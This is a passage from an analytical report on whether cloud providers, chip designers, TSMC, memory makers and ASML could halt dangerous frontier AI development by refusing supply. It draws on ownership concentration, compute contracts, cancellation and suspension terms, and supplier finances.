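The same calculation for the five hyperscalers alone also gives 4.1. But they own only 71% of the world's AI compute, and including everyone else raises the number. The effective number of owners is about 7.9 if those other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX are all tiny, and would be 5.8 if they were a single company. The true number is probably close to 7.9, since those owners include dozens of neoclouds.

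Comparing 7.9 with 4.5 slightly understates the case for suppliers, because the first figure covers all AI compute and the second covers only the part that five labs use. A better comparison would count the owners of the hardware those labs run on. Google, Meta and SpaceX supply nearly all of their own labs' compute. Anthropic's comes from Amazon and Google, and Amazon must own the Trainium chips that provide a little under half of it. OpenAI's might come almost entirely from Microsoft or be spread evenly over Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Across the most and least concentrated combinations, the effective number of owners ranges from about 4 to 6, so the ownership data do not show that going through data-centre owners reduces the number of actors.

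The effective number also gives small actors very little weight, which is a weakness in a guide to correction. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only large American developers, not the leading Chinese labs. If five more developers had 100,000 H100-equivalents each, the effective number would rise only from 4.5 to 5.2, although the number of companies that might build something dangerous would double.

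A government could reduce the number much further. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX together own about 78% of the world's AI compute, and all seven are American. The United States could in principle give them all the same order. But the five developers in the table are also American, so it could order them directly too.

### Why a large owner may have little power over a developer

A company's share of the world's chips shows how much it could affect AI in general, but its power over one developer depends on how much of that developer's compute it provides and how easily others could replace that supply. Meta owns about three times as much compute as CoreWeave, but it had no cloud business in 2025, so it could not have cut off OpenAI by refusing to rent it compute. CoreWeave could have withdrawn the capacity it supplied to OpenAI.

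At the end of 2025, Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That is a little over 2% of the AI compute sold worldwide, but Anthropic seems to have been the campus's only major user, and it got roughly 40% of its compute there. Losing the campus would probably have been a much more serious problem for Anthropic than losing access to Microsoft, even though Microsoft owned seven times as much compute as the campus had.

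It can also be hard to identify the relevant owner. Epoch AI attributes compute to companies without strict legal criteria, and some data centres have several owners. SpaceX shares ownership of Colossus 2, one of its two large sites near Memphis, with outside investors. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the compute for OpenAI to use, but Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. A developer may therefore depend on a company it has no contract with, and that company may not know who is using its chips.

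These arrangements affect which corrections are possible. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on compute that OpenAI does not direct. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude this compute, and that including it might increase the total by up to 25%. If every cloud provider closed OpenAI's account, training would stop, but copies of the models could keep running in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft would have to withdraw those copies itself. Amazon and Google similarly sell access to Anthropic's models, but Anthropic pays for that compute, and Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total.

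### Could another supplier step in?

A supplier's refusal matters less if the developer can rent compute elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with the rest going to other uses. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold were probably running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the developers' share was closer to half.

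Under the first assumption, other users had nearly 10 million H100-equivalents. These users included recommendation systems at Meta and Google, smaller AI developers, companies running models with published weights, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. OpenAI could have replaced all the computing power it rented with 18% of this capacity, and Anthropic could have done so with 12%.

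Little of this capacity is likely to be idle, though, so a developer whose cloud provider refused to serve it would have to outbid existing customers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May. Much of the capacity also belongs to the same few hyperscalers. Meta might make more money from using its chips for advertising than from renting them to a competitor, especially at short notice.

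A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them, so 200,000 chips scattered among twenty small clouds would be a poor substitute for one large data centre. Serving users is easier to divide because each copy of a model can run independently. A refusal to supply computing power would therefore be more likely to delay a training run than to keep a released model offline.

Still, one deal in 2026 showed how much capacity can move from one developer to another. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone had over 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, had built Colossus 1 for its own use before SpaceX acquired xAI, and Anthropic was using it by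 the middle of the year.

The deal cost $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic had spent on cloud compute in all of 2025, but a developer that feared losing its main supplier might well pay that much. The deal is weaker evidence of what would happen in a safety dispute, since no cloud had refused Anthropic over a dangerous model and SpaceX had no such reason to turn it away. A public warning from one cloud might make others hesitate, or they might learn from it that a large customer was looking for a new supplier.

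If all five hyperscalers refused to supply OpenAI, it would find replacing them much harder. Without them, and without CoreWeave, SpaceX and the Chinese companies, only about 3.3 million H100-equivalents remain, divided among many owners. OpenAI would need more than half of that, or over a third if everything CoreWeave and SpaceX own were included. The five hyperscalers could probably stop OpenAI from operating at anything like its present size, but all five would have to refuse.

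These comparisons are for the end of 2025, and the largest developers have grown quickly since. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its whole cloud bill for the previous year. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. If these two companies keep growing faster than the world's stock of chips, a developer that loses a major supplier will find less replacement capacity elsewhere.

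## Contracts and filings: which suppliers could cut off which developer

Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent their hardware, a supplier's power over them depends largely on their contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts for AI compute. OpenAI's total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. The next largest buyers, Microsoft and Meta, have $71 billion and $65 billion. These are face values, and some are upper limits that the buyer may never reach.

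### Who supplies whom

| Developer | Main suppliers | Smaller suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon | CoreWeave, Cerebras |
| Anthropic | SpaceX, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Broadcom (leased chips), CoreWeave, Akamai, Nscale, Lambda |
| Google DeepMind | Google | SpaceX, which rents capacity to Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Outside clouds |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | None of comparable size |

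Seven companies supply most of this compute: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Meta and CoreWeave, which was one of OpenAI's main suppliers in 2025. The other named companies bring the total to twelve. By either count, there are more suppliers than developers.

The true total is probably higher, because companies disclose these relationships unevenly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. A regulator who relied on the prospectus alone would miss Akamai and CoreWeave. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai but does not name it, although Akamai names Anthropic. CoreWeave mentions its dealings with Anthropic in press releases and an investor presentation, but neither company mentions them in its filings.

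OpenAI has no public filings, so the figures for its contracts come from suppliers' filings and company announcements. Oracle has about $300 billion in OpenAI contracts, all from the Stargate data-centre project, and Microsoft has $250 billion from an agreement OpenAI made when it restructured in October 2025. Amazon has $138 billion, which is its $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together minus Anthropic's $110 billion. CoreWeave and Cerebras, a chipmaker that also rents out its machines, have the remaining $42.4 billion between them.

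That gives Oracle 41% of OpenAI's commitments, Microsoft 34% and Amazon 19%. No single one of them could remove half of those commitments by refusing to supply OpenAI, but any two could.

These shares reflect the next several years more than today, since much of the capacity is still to come. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an OpenAI income statement in which close to half of $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft may therefore have had more power over OpenAI in the recent past than its third of the commitments suggests.

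### Which refusals would halve Anthropic's supply

Anthropic's contracts are easier to study because the company applied to sell shares to the public. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure American law requires before such a sale, and it amended the filing three times in November.

Anthropic has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on contracts that run into 2029. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads each minimum evenly over its contract to get a yearly average. For SpaceX, the table uses the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay from December 2026, when SpaceX should have delivered all the capacity.

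| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Per year | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37.2 billion | 52% |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 23% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 15% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 9% |

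Measured in dollars, SpaceX alone could cut off just over half of Anthropic's supply, more than the other three suppliers combined.

But SpaceX's share of the spending is larger than its share of the capacity. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic does not name the seller, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount from its largest customer that quarter.

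Anthropic has not disclosed how much more it pays. If SpaceX charges *p* times as much as the other three for the same compute, its share of the capacity is:

(37.2 / *p*) / (37.2 / *p* + 34.2)

If SpaceX charges just 9% more than the other three suppliers for the same capacity, its share of Anthropic's capacity falls to half. If it charges one and a half times as much, its share is 42%, and it would need one of the other three to join it to remove half of Anthropic's supply. If it charges twice as much, its share is 35%, and Google and Amazon together could remove half without SpaceX.

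The yearly averages may also understate the three clouds' importance, because Anthropic can spend more than the minimums. Clouds usually deliver this sort of capacity in stages, so they may be supplying less than the average now and more later. The table also omits Anthropic's leased chips, its smaller suppliers, and a separate agreement for Google's TPU chips that Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion for deliveries between 2028 and 2031.

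### The smallest set for all five developers

Halving the supply of all five developers at once would require at least five companies to refuse them. Google, Meta and SpaceX would have to refuse their own labs, and two of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon would have to refuse OpenAI. Anthropic's supply would be halved if Google and SpaceX refused it too, so no sixth company is needed. Google, Meta and SpaceX are the parent companies of three of the developers, so asking them to cut off their own labs amounts to asking those developers themselves.

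Leaving out the other three labs does not make suppliers a better correction point. Halving the supply of both OpenAI and Anthropic would take three companies, two to reach half of OpenAI's supply and one more to reach half of Anthropic's. If SpaceX's contract ended and Anthropic did not replace the capacity, Amazon and Microsoft would together hold 53% of OpenAI's commitments and 52% of what remained of Anthropic's four. Two suppliers could then halve the supply of both developers, but that is still no fewer companies than the developers themselves.

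Losing half of its compute might not force Anthropic to withdraw a model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts total spending on compute and infrastructure in that period at 55% of revenue, which makes that spending about $9 billion. If the two figures are comparable, serving customers took roughly a quarter of the compute, so Anthropic could have lost half and kept serving them by cutting back on research.

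Anthropic can run its work on Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software the company built to assign each job to a suitable chip at one of several clouds. Anthropic mainly uses this software to save money, but it also reduces the company's dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could also bid high for replacement capacity.

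Suppliers have a more direct way to limit who uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to it through their cloud platforms, and Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. If the three platforms stopped offering a dangerous model, many business customers would lose their usual way of buying it, but Anthropic would keep all its compute. Anthropic could still sell to them directly, so withdrawing the model would work best as a quick first step while Anthropic or a government decided what to do.

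### When the parties can end the contracts

The cancellation terms that journalists have reported from Anthropic's filings mostly concern Anthropic's own right to cancel. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a material breach, meaning a serious violation of the agreement, and does not fix it. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft fails to deliver. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

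These terms make it expensive for a cloud provider to refuse service over a safety concern. Refusing without a contractual right to do so might well be a material breach. Anthropic could then sue, and could also end the agreement and stop owing the minimum, which for Amazon was initially $110 billion. A provider's lawyers would probably want a clear right to suspend service, or a government order, before agreeing to cut off a customer this large.

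Fixed payments also make it harder for a developer to correct itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's revenue in the third quarter. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic withdrew its models for three months, it would lose most of its income but still owe most of its bills. Its cash would cover a pause of that length, but a developer with smaller reserves might not be able to afford one.

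AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's $730.4 billion in contracts. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and Cerebras, is partly cancelable. The public record does not show whether Oracle or Microsoft is allowed to stop serving OpenAI over a safety concern.

Some of Anthropic's planned capacity depends on other people's decisions. On November 2 it put its commitments at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion (24%) is either terminable or conditional on something that has not happened yet, such as a supplier getting financing, a site or regulatory approval. A bank that declines to lend to a new cloud company, or an agency that refuses a permit, could therefore slow Anthropic's growth without dealing with Anthropic. But *Anthropic, Amended*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, so blocking it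 would do little about a model that was dangerous today.

### The SpaceX contract and Musk's statement

SpaceX is the only large supplier with a published right to stop supplying Anthropic for any reason. In May 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company could reclaim its compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. If the contract includes that right, SpaceX would be a correction point by design.

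None of the published terms of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX mentions harm. SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), gives the original price of $1.25 billion a month, the end date of May 2029 and a right for either side to leave with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the same terms. SpaceX later added that neither side could give notice during the first three months.

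Musk's other explanations for the short term were commercial. On May 28 he called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He also warned that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him as saying that SpaceX had not committed to leasing the site for years.

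The contract may contain an unpublished harm clause. American regulators asked SpaceX at the end of May whether it had considered filing the agreements, and SpaceX replied that the rules did not require it to. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the kinds of contracts among the 33 exhibits attached to Anthropic's October filing, and the SpaceX agreements are not on the list. Large parts of the commercial contracts that Anthropic filed are blacked out.

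SpaceX doesn't need a harm clause to leave. It told regulators that either side could use the 90-day exit "without adverse contractual consequences", so Musk could cite harm to humanity, or no reason at all. The practical value of a harm clause would be speed, and on this point the published terms became less useful after Musk's statement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, sets the two versions side by side:

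| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price at full delivery | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

As SpaceX rented out more capacity, it accepted a longer wait before it could take any back. If Anthropic released a dangerous model in early December 2026, SpaceX could use the ordinary exit to withdraw the first block about four months later and the second nearly two months after that. A training run of several weeks could finish before either date. From spring 2027 the delay will be 90 days, which is still too long for most emergencies.

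There is also some reason to doubt that SpaceX would act on safety grounds. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk went from calling Anthropic "evil" to doing business with it within three months. The deal turned unused compute into revenue shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public, and it helped a competitor of OpenAI, whose chief executive is Musk's rival. The contract also lets SpaceX leave without giving reasons, so if it did leave, outsiders could not easily tell whether the motive was safety or business.

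### Suspension clauses in standard cloud terms

Ordinary cloud customers agree to let the provider suspend them much faster than this. As of 2025, Amazon's standard customer agreement allowed it to suspend an account as soon as it gave notice if the customer's use created a security risk, could expose Amazon or someone else to legal liability, or might be fraudulent. Amazon could also suspend a customer who broke the agreement or did not pay. Customers continued to owe fees during a suspension.

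Under Google's standard terms, a customer who broke the acceptable-use policy had 24 hours to fix the problem before Google could suspend the service. But Google could suspend it immediately to protect its own systems or other customers, or to comply with the law. Microsoft promised to give reasonable notice unless it thought an immediate suspension was necessary, and to suspend no more of the service than it had to.

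Acceptable-use policies list the behaviour that can trigger these powers. All three companies prohibit illegal activity, attacks on other computers and the spread of malware. Amazon also prohibits customers from using its services, or letting others use them, to encourage violence or other serious harm.

Rules like these give a cloud stronger grounds for acting against misuse of a released model than for stopping a training run. If criminals were using a released model to break into hospitals, the cloud could argue that the developer was letting others misuse the cloud's service, or that continuing to host the model exposed the cloud to lawsuits. Training a very capable model is legal, and doing so despite a credible forecast that the model will be dangerous does not obviously break any of the rules. The liability clause comes closest to applying, but the cloud would have to explain why it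 might be liable for something that a customer had not yet released.

There is little evidence on whether these clauses apply to the largest developers. A company that commits $100 billion negotiates its own contract, and its lawyers would surely try to narrow the provider's right to suspend service on notice. They might succeed, because cloud providers want the business so much. Heim and colleagues' finding that cloud providers already cut off customers routinely therefore applies better to small accounts than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

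A regulator could fix this more easily than most problems in this area. It could require every large compute contract to let the cloud provider suspend service when a named authority finds a serious danger, and could state that doing so is not a breach. The provider would then keep its claim to the minimum payments, and the developer would know in advance the conditions for suspension.

### What suppliers would lose

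Some suppliers could afford to lose a developer's business much more easily than others. SpaceX's filings refer to its largest customer only as "Customer B". This customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5% in the third, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B is Anthropic, and the sums fit. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Adding it Up*, compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with the revenue of each supplier:

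| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale has promised Anthropic far more capacity than its present business could support, so refusing to supply Anthropic might ruin Nscale. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could each lose their Anthropic contract and remain very profitable, so they can more easily refuse on principle, though the loss would be noticeable for their cloud divisions. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September, by Sean's calculation.

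SpaceX has argued that it depends on Anthropic much less than these figures imply. It told regulators that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was so scarce, or that SpaceX could use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since it would have had to file any contract on which its business substantially depended. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI and others were looking for compute at the time. But SpaceX made the claim in June, when the price was $1.25 billion a month. Finding a new tenant at $3.1 billion a month would be harder, and each month without one would cost SpaceX more than half of what Customer B paid it in the third quarter.

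The shortage of computing capacity helps SpaceX find another customer, but it would also make it harder for Anthropic to find another supplier. If a glut followed, SpaceX would have trouble replacing a customer that provides over a third of its revenue, and Anthropic could move its work cheaply.

Amazon and Google have a further reason to hesitate because they own part of Anthropic. Amazon valued its investment at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic had committed to spend with it. If cutting off Anthropic reduced that value by a fifth, Amazon would lose about $48 billion, or more than four years of the minimum payments. Amazon has a financial interest in keeping Anthropic in business, and probably also in preventing a disaster that would destroy the company. It might therefore press for a quiet fix long before it considered a public refusal.

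Suppliers that wanted to influence Anthropic would have to use their contracts, their financing or persuasion, because they could not do so through shareholder votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust of outside experts can choose a majority of the board. Amazon's ownership is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap.

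Financing lets suppliers apply some pressure without refusing to supply Anthropic. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in instalments that depend on how much computing capacity is in place. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and accepts up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent, at a rate that rises from 9% to 13% while Anthropic is in breach. According to Zinner, these conditions concern revenue, capacity and other compute contracts. No reported condition concerns the safety of Anthropic's models, but suppliers could make each new instalment depend on a safety review. Anthropic has more than $130 billion in reserve, so the threat of losing an instalment would be mild.

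Anthropic also warns investors that its suppliers, as competitors, might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its business from serving it. If Google or Microsoft reduced Anthropic's capacity, an outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether safety was a reason.

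## Production data: chip designers, factories and what in-house chips change

The cloud companies that serve OpenAI and Anthropic get their chips from far fewer suppliers. Every layer of chip production has a lower effective number of companies than frontier AI development, which had about 4.5 at the end of 2025.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Effective number | Rough time to replace the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
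| Chip design | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | 2.1 | Over a year for one new design |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC about 90% | 1.2 | Four years or more for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, nearly all | About 1 | Probably two years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 2.6 | Probably well over a year |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 1 | A decade or more |

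The design shares are for the last quarter of 2025 and the memory shares for the second quarter of 2026.

### The suppliers at each layer

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each shipped fewer than 230,000. Nvidia could therefore withhold most of the world's new AI compute by itself. Withholding 90% would require Nvidia, Google and AMD to act together.

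TSMC's market share depends on which companies count as its competitors. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects that in 2026 TSMC will have 44% of a broad market that includes companies making chips to their own designs. Counterpoint Research looks at companies that make chips for others and puts TSMC's share at 75% for the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6%. Much of that market consists of older, simpler chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% (range 85% to 95%) for chips at 5 nanometres and below, which include the leading AI chips.

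Advanced packaging is even more concentrated, because nearly all high-end AI chips are packaged with TSMC's CoWoS process. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000. A rival starting from a small base would probably also need about two years to replace much of this capacity.

Packaging is also more specific to AI than the rest of TSMC's business. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, compared with about 12% of leading-edge processor production. If TSMC stopped all CoWoS work, the effects would therefore fall almost entirely on AI. TSMC also knows whose design it is making, so it can refuse a single customer without stopping a whole process.

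Shares of the high-bandwidth memory market have shifted quickly. In Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix falls from 64% to 50% in a year, while Samsung rises from 15% to 33%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of this memory in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. The figures are approximate because Bernstein worked from Korean export statistics. But if Micron sold at least as much as it did in one quarter of 2025, nearly $2 billion, no company had half the market. Two memory makers would then have to refuse to sell in order to cut the supply by half, whereas a year earlier SK Hynix could have done so alone.

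Replacing a memory maker takes time because each new product has to pass the chip designer's tests. SK Hynix had trouble with the signals in HBM4, the newest generation of this memory, which delayed full production until the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Samsung had started shipping HBM4 in February. It expected its HBM4 sales to more than triple in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). But Samsung needed a year to gain 18 percentage points of market share, so it and Micron would probably need considerably longer to replace everything SK Hynix makes. The dependence is also expensive for chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the four large designers' spending on chip components by late 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

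ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography. It shipped its first prototype machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not start high-volume production with EUV until around 2019. A new competitor could learn from ASML's work, but it would still have to build a network of specialised suppliers.

### The chips that developers and clouds design for themselves

At least two companies usually work on an in-house chip. A company such as Google or OpenAI decides what the chip should do, and a partner such as Broadcom turns that into a design a factory can make.

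| Chip | Designers | Manufacturer | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google with Broadcom, and MediaTek for one version | TSMC | About 2 million H100-equivalents from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon with Marvell and Alchip | TSMC | About 221,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft | TSMC | Far smaller than Google's or Amazon's |
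| Meta MTIA | Meta with Broadcom | TSMC | Far smaller so far, with 3 gigawatts planned by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | OpenAI with Broadcom | TSMC | First deployment planned for late 2026, 1.3 gigawatts contracted for 2027 |

According to Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point*, the latest TPU, Trainium, Maia and MTIA chips are all made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI's chip is too. Google, Amazon and OpenAI also use high-bandwidth memory, which they can get only from the same three companies that supply Nvidia.

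Google's in-house chip programme is by far the largest. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power was double that of the previous quarter's shipments, and it was also about double that of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, nine months earlier. Quarterly sales of all AI compute have also been doubling about every nine months. If that trend held, Google's share of new compute was still about a fifth, and TPU shipments had grown with the market without taking much share from Nvidia.

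Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least reliable in the collection, because they rest on indirect evidence and limited coverage by analysts. Meta's chip programme is still small, but the company plans to catch up. As of June 2026, Broadcom had an initial order from Meta for 1 gigawatt of MTIA chips and networking equipment, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

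When OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip in June 2026, it had samples running in its laboratory and planned to deploy the chip by the end of the year. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, and believes this is the fastest development of any such advanced chip (OpenAI, 2026). Including the time the factory needed to make the samples, even this unusually fast project probably took 15 months or more from initial design to first use. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the work, so design times may keep falling.

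Broadcom has a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029. Shilov (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, gives the chip's power as 700 watts and its rated 8-bit speed as 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, about 1.7 times that of an H100. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips do. If the 1.3 gigawatts cover the whole data centre, they would run:

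1.3 billion watts / 1,400 watts ≈ 930,000 chips, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents

That is nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Anthropic gets Google's TPUs through Broadcom. It agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and Broadcom was delivering them in high volume by mid-2026. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports plans for 5 gigawatts in the next year and another 10 in the year after. Because the chips are Google's, Google could in principle refuse to let Anthropic have more.

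### What this does to Nvidia's leverage

Competing chips have already weakened Nvidia's position. Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped about 1.42 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI added in that whole year. These companies were making enough chips to replace Nvidia's if it had refused to supply OpenAI, although Google and Amazon wanted much of their output for themselves.

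But those two companies still buy a lot from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that each provided about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion. Many cloud customers prefer Nvidia's chips, and one industry analyst says that a shortage of TPUs has forced Google to buy Nvidia's in large quantities. Google still needs Nvidia because its own chip is an alternative for only some of its work.

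The effect also differs between training and inference, which means running a finished model for users. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, and Shilov doubts that the low-precision format it runs fastest is good enough for training. Nvidia will therefore probably keep its leverage over OpenAI's training longer than over OpenAI's products. The MTIA chips that Broadcom expected to ship in late 2026 are also for inference, as well as recommendations. Google, by contrast, trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

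But a chip that only does inference can still help with training by freeing other chips for it. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute that served users came to some 870,000 H100-equivalents. If Jalapeño took over that work, OpenAI could move the Nvidia chips to training and double its training capacity without buying more of them. A refusal by Nvidia to sell OpenAI more chips would then take longer to hold back its next model.

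Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, cites analysts who expect Nvidia's share of inference to fall from over 90% to between 20% and 30% by 2028. The starting figure looks too high, given how many TPUs Google already runs. A decline is plausible, but Nvidia could lose much of the inference market and still be the main supplier of chips for training.

Broadcom has gained some of the leverage that Nvidia is losing. Four of the five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) get chips through Broadcom or expect to soon. Broadcom alone could not stop any of them, because all four have access to other chips. They can also change partners, though slowly. Google hired MediaTek to work on one version of its newest TPU. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying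 that Broadcom shipped its own version first even though MediaTek had started earlier. Tan has an interest in making that comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that Google still has a supply agreement with Broadcom for networking and other components, which runs through 2031.

Each new chip with its own designer can add a company to the cut set at the design layer, but not at the manufacturing layer as long as TSMC makes all of these chips. The common claim that in-house chips weaken Nvidia's leverage but not TSMC's or ASML's is therefore about right for now. Tom's Hardware made much the same point in September 2025, before OpenAI had unveiled its chip. It said an in-house design would still need scarce memory and TSMC's packaging, neither of which OpenAI or Broadcom controls.

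In-house chips could even let TSMC act against a single developer. TSMC may not know which AI company will use a Blackwell chip it makes for Nvidia, but it knows that a Jalapeño is for OpenAI, so it could refuse to make more without affecting other developers. OpenAI could respond by renting more Nvidia chips, which TSMC also makes. To prevent this without cutting off Nvidia's other customers, TSMC would need help from Nvidia or from the clouds that rent to OpenAI.

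### Attempts to manufacture somewhere else

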